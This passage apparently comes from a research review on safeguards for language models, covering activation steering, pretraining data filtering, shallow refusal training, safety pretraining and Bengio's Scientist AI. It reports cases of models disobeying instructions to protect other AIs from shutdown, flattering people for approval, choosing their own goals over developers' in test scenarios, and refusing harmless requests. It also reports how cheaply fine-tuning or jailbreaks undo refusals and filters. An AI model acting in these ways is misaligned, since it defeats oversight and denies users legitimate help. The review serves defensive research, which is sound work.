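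The effect depended mainly on how each trait's direction lined up with the direction for refusal, and had little to do with what the trait means. Suppose refusal is (0, 1) and the direction for some trait is (0.8, −0.6). Every unit of steering towards the trait also moves the model 0.6 units away from refusal. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success of one simple jailbreak. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap, which would leave (0.8, 0) in the example, the side effect consistently shrank. A developer could make the same correction before using a direction in a product.

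The correction may not be enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction is typically about 0.016 in magnitude (1/√4096), so there is almost no overlap to remove. Even so, the conference version reports that random steering raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with autoencoder features for harmless concepts had a comparable effect.

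The steering vectors in these tests were large, at least three quarters as long as the average activation and sometimes twice as long, so gentler steering may be safer. But Korznikov and colleagues also found that a feature that made the model comply with one request it would normally refuse often failed to do so with another. A developer therefore can't simply list the dangerous features and avoid them.

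Even steering that makes a model more useful can make it easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to follow instructions, or to write in the data format JSON, made jailbreaks substantially more successful. The steering made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. This fits the evidence cited by Sam and colleagues that refusal training often affects only the first few tokens.

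Steering towards safety can reduce harmful answers, as CC-Delta and BarrierSteer both did. But a company that steers for safety and style at the same time would have to test the two together, because even a direction that looks harmless or has a reassuring label can have side effects.

### Use in real products

It is unclear whether any developer uses steering as a safeguard in a commercial model. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, described using capping in production as an open challenge. Anthropic's classifiers protect Claude using a probe that reads its activations but doesn't change them. The steering experiments in this section used open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights, and Tran and colleagues list tests on leading models as future work.

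Steering is also of little use once a model's weights are public, because anyone who has them can remove a safeguard that depends on a single direction.

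## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model from the start?

Someone who holds a model's weights can switch off its steering and train away its refusals, but neither helps if the model never learned what they want to know. Refusal training may leave a recipe for mustard gas in the weights, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds. If the recipe was missing from the training data, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, similarly argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses.

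A developer could filter the pretraining data so that the model is never trained on the dangerous documents. A developer could also try to delete the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

### How a filter picks documents

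*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the blog post, describes each step of a filter for knowledge about biological weapons. The researchers first defined the topic using a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects with possible military uses, such as virology. These papers are fairly harmless and stand in for information too dangerous to study openly.

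The researchers then screened documents for technical terms. A language model listed terms from the papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were much less common in general biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. About 92% of web documents passed this way, which saved compute because no neural network had to process them.

The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in one test, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The researchers therefore sent flagged documents to a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples, which could judge a passage by its meaning. They set its threshold at a probability of only about 1% because they preferred losing some harmless biology to keeping something dangerous. Building and running both stages used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. As in Anthropic's cascade for live conversations,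 the total stays low because the first stage needs little computation.

A second stage can also make a filter worse. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier of the same kind as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to remove text about weapons. They then had a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check what the small one flagged. The larger model had scored best on their test documents, but a model trained on data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real web pages.

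With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more from a mixture richer in science and instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the two tests of hazardous knowledge.

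| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list for web text, both stages for the final mixture | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

In the completion test, the model is given only the question, and the researchers check which of four answers it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at or barely above chance. When they were given all four options, they scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model.

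Some of that remaining advantage may come from clues in the options. On the original multiple-choice test, someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues could remain, so the completion test is probably the better measure of what the models knew.

General ability barely changed, so the filter was selective. But the unfiltered model was weak, scoring only 18 points above guessing on the multiple-choice test. The experiment shows that filtering can remove most of what a modest model would have learned, but not how much a leading model could work out from the biology that remains.

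The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this tenfold improvement in its advice on open-weight models. The improvement is large, but the older defences were weak, since several hundred steps can undo them.

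10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. A later study of protein models estimates that reversing the filter costs under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The collection of papers is part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good an attacker's text would need to be.

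Filtering was less effective when the researchers changed the model's activations instead of its weights. This attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but not on the completion test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the model better at exploiting clues in the answer options, without giving it new knowledge.

### Combining filtering with circuit breakers

*Circuit breakers* are a form of further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The training keeps the model's activations on harmless text the same as they were beforehand, but pushes its activations on harmful text towards a direction at right angles to the original, so that later stages of the model can no longer use the information the original activations held.

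Before any tampering, circuit breakers and filtering performed about equally well, with circuit breakers slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on completion. Their results diverged after further training, even when it was unrelated to biology. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breakers by accident.

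Circuit breakers worked better than filtering when the dangerous information came from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could read the answer and repeat it, but models with circuit breakers mostly could not. Combining filtering with circuit breakers also improved resistance to attacks on activations and to prompts that contained solved examples. No model, even with both protections, withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

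An AI agent that can search the web might find such an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could then find it too, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring if the model can explain a paper the user would not understand, or combine several. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends filtering alongside other defences.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

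### Removing words instead of documents

A web page about growing vegetables indoors may mention foodborne disease in one sentence. A document filter must keep or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related.

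They used a sparse autoencoder to find the medical words and phrases in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier to find them in the full training data. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and the training objective excluded the model's predictions at those positions. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

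Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C*

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C* is the computation after which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and no worse in other subjects.

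Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights when they filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in a less common programming language. They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models get more of their improvement from subject-specific facts, which a filter can withhold.

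The 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort. To restore the largest model's medical performance, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*.

Token filtering did not stop a model from learning which questions to refuse, which might be a risk when a model knows nothing about a subject. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering and refusal training may therefore work well together.

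### Are larger models harder to restore?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measured how hard it is to restore a filtered ability at five model sizes. The models learn from proteins, which are chains of amino acids, by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. Biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, but the same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights, so add-on layers offer little protection.

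The researchers trained models with and without viral proteins in the data. At every model size, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations was 0.124 lower with filtering. Much of the decline was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for some other viral families hardly changed.

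The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows how much computation this took for proteins from unclassified viruses and from viruses that infect bacteria. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the costs are based on the study's assumption that a leading AI chip costs $4 an hour.

| Weights in the model | Computation to restore performance (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
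|---|---:|---:|
| 8 million or 35 million | under 0.04 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The largest model has 20 times as many weights as the 150-million one but needed at least 30 times as much computation to restore. If this trend continued, filtering might be a serious obstacle in far larger models, but it is not one at 3 billion weights. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so the largest model needed about 5,700 exaFLOPs for its 315 billion tokens. Undoing the filter took less than half a percent of that. This estimate leaves out the effort of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

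The filtered models could also regain some of their lost ability without any viral data. When the researchers trained the largest one on laboratory measurements of nonviral proteins, its predictions of viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Still, the result suggests that permitted knowledge can sometimes replace part of what a filter removed.

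Rathi and Radford reported that larger models need a smaller share of their original training data to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of original training data used to calculate that share. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data.

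Whether filtering becomes more or less durable as models grow depends on whether durability is measured by the amount of text, the share of training data or the computation needed to undo it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered medical text, and gave larger models more training data. Between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights, the text needed to undo the filter fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. As a share of the original training data, it fell by a factor of about 12. But the computation needed rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more computation in a larger model.

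The 0.10 million tokens, equivalent to about 16 of the papers in the *Deep Ignorance* collection, are also far fewer than that study's 300 million, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. A model may reach that point largely by adapting to the vocabulary and style, and may need much more training to answer questions correctly.

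Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by training against the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the largest model for one step to make the correct next token in a medical document less likely. This raised the amount of text needed to recover the removed knowledge about twentyfold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens, but an attacker would still need only about 335 papers. The added steps had little effect on general performance.

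### What is hard to filter out

Many facts have both good and harmful uses, and a filter that removes them does so for every reader. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, medical filtering made every model worse at biology questions. Better classifiers could reduce this damage, but Roland and colleagues warn that two abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly if they overlap too much.

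The developer also has to choose which topics to filter out before training begins. If the developer discovers a new danger later, it must retrain the model or use unlearning. Adding missing knowledge later is easier. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could do this fairly efficiently with a filtered model, and they suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users.

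Roland and colleagues propose a method, GRAM, that lets a developer decide after training which sensitive topics to remove from a model. GRAM adds a small module to the model for each topic. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but trains the rest of the model only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can later remove any combination of modules, so one training run with four topics provides 16 possible models. Deleting a module before publishing the weights would keep that topic from the public.

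GRAM also works better than ordinary filtering when some sensitive documents are unlabelled. In one test, the researchers hid half of the labels, so an ordinary filter let many sensitive documents through. The filtered models then predicted text on the forbidden topics as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training. Models trained with GRAM did as well as a normal model that had completed 60%, so they still learned a lot about those topics. The researchers have not tested the method on leading models or checked how later training as an assistant would affect it.

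Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than facts about biological viruses. A model that can read code, notice mistakes and test its own repairs already has much of what it needs to find a security flaw. Roland and colleagues removed papers on cybersecurity but kept ordinary program code. They measured how well the model predicted the papers and did not test whether it could break into anything. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for text containing the unwanted knowledge and may miss text that builds the ability in less obvious ways. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities.

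Filtering may also do little to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to obey harmful requests, almost anywhere, because these behaviors don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to behave well has to teach it good conduct as well as withhold dangerous information.

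## Can good conduct be taught during pretraining?

Refusal training comes after pretraining, and further training can easily undo it. Several research groups have therefore tried to teach good conduct earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text.

### How shallow refusal training is

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin a reply that way rarely go on to help.

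The researchers also compared the two versions token by token on a set of harmful answers, using a measure called KL divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the refusal-trained model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability from the pretrained version, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the only possible openings are a refusal and an agreement. If refusal training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.05 to 0.96, D is about 2.7. If it changes the probabilities of two continuations later in the answer from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each, D is only about 0.02. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 7B, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest, so refusal training does little to stop an answer that has begun without a refusal.

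Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. And a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that training would penalise.

Shallow training is also quick to undo. Llama 2 initially gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, but this rose to 87.9% after six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples. Newer models have the same weakness. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training five models on harmful examples cut their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

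None of this proves that good conduct has to be taught during pretraining. Qi and colleagues made refusals more robust by post-training on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and make a decision before it answers. But better post-training has limits too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. No method met all three of the paper's goals, which were to keep refusals from depending on a few fragile parts of the network, preserve general ability and allow refusals to be corrected with small edits.

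### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text itself. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than any leading model. They prepared its data in four steps:

- **Filtering.** Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5.
- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to explain its dangers. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
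- **Refusals.** Text that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons. The researchers turned these conversations into moral essays as well.
- **Tags.** The researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages, at 5% of token positions.

After this training, the model can predict where the warning marker is likely to appear. A procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions while the model writes. It keeps several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and chooses the most probable of the rest. If the marker's probabilities after four continuations are 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if the model rates them as the most probable text. SafeBeam works much like an add-on layer, except that it needs a model trained with the marker.

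The table gives attack success rates in percent. Before refusal training, the "attacks" are the beginnings of harmful texts for the model to complete. After refusal training, they are plain harmful requests from public test sets, not jailbreaks.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining and SafeBeam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After refusal training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
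| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The study's main claim is that the rate fell from 38.8% to about 8%, the figures in the first and last columns of the bottom row. The training text alone lowered the rate to 23.0%, only about half of that fall, and SafeBeam accounts for the rest. Maini and colleagues describe the harm from mathematics training as marginal for their models, but without SafeBeam that training raised the rate from 0.7% to 23.0%.

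Filtering on its own did not help. A model trained only on the safest text had a rate of 43.8% after the mathematics training, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral essays lowered it to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues credit the essays with the largest gain, but their chart shows that the essays reduced the rate the least.

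The researchers also tried introducing the tags only after pretraining. The attack success rate after mathematics training was then about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text. This suggests that starting early helps. However, the 8% matches the result for the complete system, so the rewritten text and refusals may explain part of the difference.

SafeLM did worse when another group tested it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained it further on harmful examples, and it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or over 60% with SafeBeam. SafeLM also refused harmless requests, including one for help advertising nappies and one for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, which it called culturally inappropriate. It scored 13% on a test of following instructions, against 27% for a comparison model without safety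 pretraining. In the original study, safety pretraining had not increased refusals of 300 harmless requests. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the two models also had different post-training, so the pretraining text may not have caused the false refusals.

### When should the lessons start?

Sam and colleagues, all of whom had worked on SafeLM, used the same materials to study timing. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

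The best time to introduce safety material depended on how the model produced its answers. With SafeBeam, it was usually best to include it from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, introducing it after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models before any further training, and 20% worked best after the models had trained on mathematics. The model that never received the safety material was the most harmful immediately after pretraining.

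Models that began safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted an automated jailbreak attack much better than models that began it at the start or never had it, but only when they generated text with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference. The researchers tuned the attack to each model but did not design it to defeat SafeBeam, so an attacker who knew about SafeBeam might do better.

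The experiment also can't separate the effect of starting earlier from the effect of training on more safety material. A model that started 20% of the way through training was trained on 480 billion tokens of the mixture containing safety material, while one that started at 60% was trained on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that protecting against specific dangers, such as biological weapons, would probably take more work.

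A probe could also distinguish harmful from harmless text more accurately in models that had received the safety material from the start, especially if the material included tags. A developer might therefore use safety pretraining to make an add-on layer work better, even if the model's own refusals remained fragile.

### Training a model to check itself

Li and colleagues argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour from entirely safe text. To test this, they trained models with 135 million weights on facts about fictional drugs. Users could ask what a drug does, including its side effects, but not which drug would cause a particular injury. Although the researchers removed every training text that answered a forbidden question, one attack still got the right answer to 30.6% of those questions, because a model that knows a drug causes heart failure can work backwards from heart failure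 to the drug. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly solved the problem, but it also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches the model to assess the safety of text as it goes along. The researchers split ordinary training documents into pieces of about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each piece from a small version of the guard model Qwen3Guard. An "unsafe" verdict included the type of harm and ended the document. Post-training used the same format. The finished model writes verdicts throughout its answers and stops when it labels its own text unsafe. In one test, it began explaining how to break into a car, labelled the text as an illegal act and stopped.

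This addresses the shallowness of refusal training, because the model has in effect learned to act as its own guardrail classifier and can still stop after a bad opening.

To find out which stage mattered, the researchers added the verdicts to pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that a model with 1.7 billion weights complied with. The first two columns of results come from an automated attack using two public sets of requests, and the last comes from tests in which the model's answer already began with harmful text.

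| Verdicts in the training data | Attack on DirectHarm4 | Attack on AdvBench | Harmful opening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Post-training only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Adding verdicts only in post-training achieved more than four fifths of the total reduction in failures in every column. Adding them only in pretraining achieved no reduction, and the failure rate on AdvBench was much higher than with no verdicts. But adding them to both stages cut the failures that remained after post-training alone by 41% to 79%, so verdicts in pretraining are useful if later training reinforces them. The model trained on verdicts in both stages also recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when it had learned from them only in post-training.

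The advantage appeared at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion weights. However, models that learned to give verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognising harm, so including verdicts in pretraining might add less in a much larger model. General ability was about the same with and without the verdicts.

The method also gives little protection once the weights are public. After Li and colleagues trained the model on harmful examples, it complied with 79.5% of harmful requests. Even harmless training raised compliance from zero to about 21%. They reduced the figure after harmful training to 7% by mixing about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data and prompting the model to begin each answer with a verdict. A company that lets customers adapt a model on its own servers could insist on both precautions, but somebody who has downloaded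 the weights can ignore them.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

All these methods teach a model about harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to Bengio's main worry, that a model may behave badly without being asked to. The internet contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text might learn to expect AIs to act this way, and then do so itself when told that it is an AI.

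The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more had ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

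The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
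|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, and it extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. They worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many describe an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right choice.

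The evidence that bad examples cause bad conduct is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% may mostly reflect the lack of a clear preference. The bad examples also made no difference in scenarios they did not cover.

All the models then went through identical post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. It might have shrunk further with more relevant post-training, since the safety examples were mostly about misuse, not deception or power-seeking. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary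 one, perhaps because later training can correct bad conduct more easily if a model already recognises it.

The good examples can be added late in training. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, using about a tenth as many invented documents, the final model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing pretrained model without paying to train a new one. General ability fell by a small but noticeable amount, with average scores on seven tests dropping from 49% to 47% with the late documents and to 45% with documents throughout.

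These results show only which action a small model selects from a list, not what a capable agent would do over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a standard part of training at leading companies. In a further test, the good examples failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

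### Do the lessons survive later training?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a value taught through documents could fade quickly. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on compassionate answers to questions. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the version trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of ordinary assistant training, the advantage was gone, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text to learn from. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant.

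*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reported a tougher test, with models of up to 110 billion weights. The models had to choose crews for fictional trading ships. Before teaching them the task, the researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The training examples for the task were ambiguous, because the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice.

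When the two motives later conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had therefore determined which motive the model followed, which the examples had left open. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The charter motive was no more robust than the profit motive, since a few contrary examples also reduced how often the profit-trained model chose profit, from 92% to 46%.

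The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the task examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, a real improvement but a poor result for a safety rule. The improvement was smaller when the documents only described those two rules without showing anyone following them. This seriously weakens the hope that documents could prepare a model for situations nobody has thought to demonstrate.

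Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a model with 26 billion weights, the charter documents made much less difference after reinforcement learning than after training on example answers. Some models that reasoned in writing quoted the charter but still chose the more profitable crew.

Baines and colleagues caution that leading companies may use better methods than the ones they tested. Their fictional task is also much simpler than real work. But they found a problem that would affect tests of more realistic systems too. In ordinary conversation, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it 13% of the time, so an evaluator who only asked the models about their values could not have told them apart.

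## What would it take to change the training objective itself?

Training a model on documents about good conduct changes its training data, but the model still learns by predicting the next token and, later, by earning rewards. Some researchers think these objectives are the underlying problem. Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero have published a detailed alternative, Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate what is true.

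### Why the objective might be to blame

Bengio worries that imitation passes on human drives and that reinforcement learning can produce goals nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he adds that after training, a model behaves as if it were still being rewarded. If the reward was human approval, the model may keep flattering people, because flattery often earned more approval than the truth.

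It is hard to tell which stage of training causes a particular behaviour. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models in tests have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He attributes this to imitation, since people protect others like themselves and it isn't clear how the model would benefit. But his later essay says that agents seeking reward can also cooperate when their goals overlap, which might explain the same behaviour. Bengio presents both explanations as hypotheses. Tice and colleagues found only weak evidence that stories about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly, though they did not test the effect of human self-preservation in ordinary text.

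Korbak and colleagues tried earlier to change the pretraining objective in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used software to score training text for faults such as offensive language and leaked personal details, and compared several objectives that used the scores. In the best one, the model trained on passages labelled good or bad and was then prompted for good text. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. But the model still learned to imitate text, and labelling text for offensiveness does not discourage it from imitating polite falsehoods.

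### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

Scientist AI would learn from the same raw documents as today's models, but software would first rewrite them as statements that are either true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of statement. Most would be *communication acts*, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record only that the society made this claim. Even "Hello!" can become a true statement this way, because somebody said it.

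A much smaller number of statements, including mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements, would appear as plain facts. Because the two forms look different, a user could later choose which one to use in a question. The user could ask what a person would say about the Earth using the first form, or ask for the probability that the Earth is flat using the second.

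A model learns little about politics or psychology from proofs and programs, because almost all the evidence in those fields is what people have said. The training process therefore requires the model to estimate the probability that X is true whenever it tries to explain why somebody said X. Claims like X, which the data never confirm directly, are called *latent variables*. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other latent variables that might help explain the statement, such as the claim that the speaker belongs to a group that shares the belief.

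The model could wrongly treat "X is true" as another way of writing "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it not to, because facts explain more than claims do. If a compound is poisonous, that fact accounts for laboratory results, hospital records and warnings in several languages, whereas "people say it is poisonous" accounts only for the warnings. They list this as an assumption and suggest testing it by asking a trained model about the same claim in both forms, in paraphrase and across languages.

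### From 70 sources to a probability

Suppose 70 of 100 sources assert X and 30 deny it. A model that simply imitated them would assert X with probability 0.70.

Scientist AI should instead consider how likely this much agreement would be if X were true and if it were false. Suppose X had a probability of 0.2 before anyone looked at the sources. Suppose also that such agreement has a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, since people often repeat one another's mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

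P(X given the agreement) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

The sources make X more believable, but it is still probably false. If a laboratory then got a result that occurs 90% of the time when X is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the probability of X would rise to 0.82. If that probability had started at 0.5, the sources alone would have raised it to 0.67.

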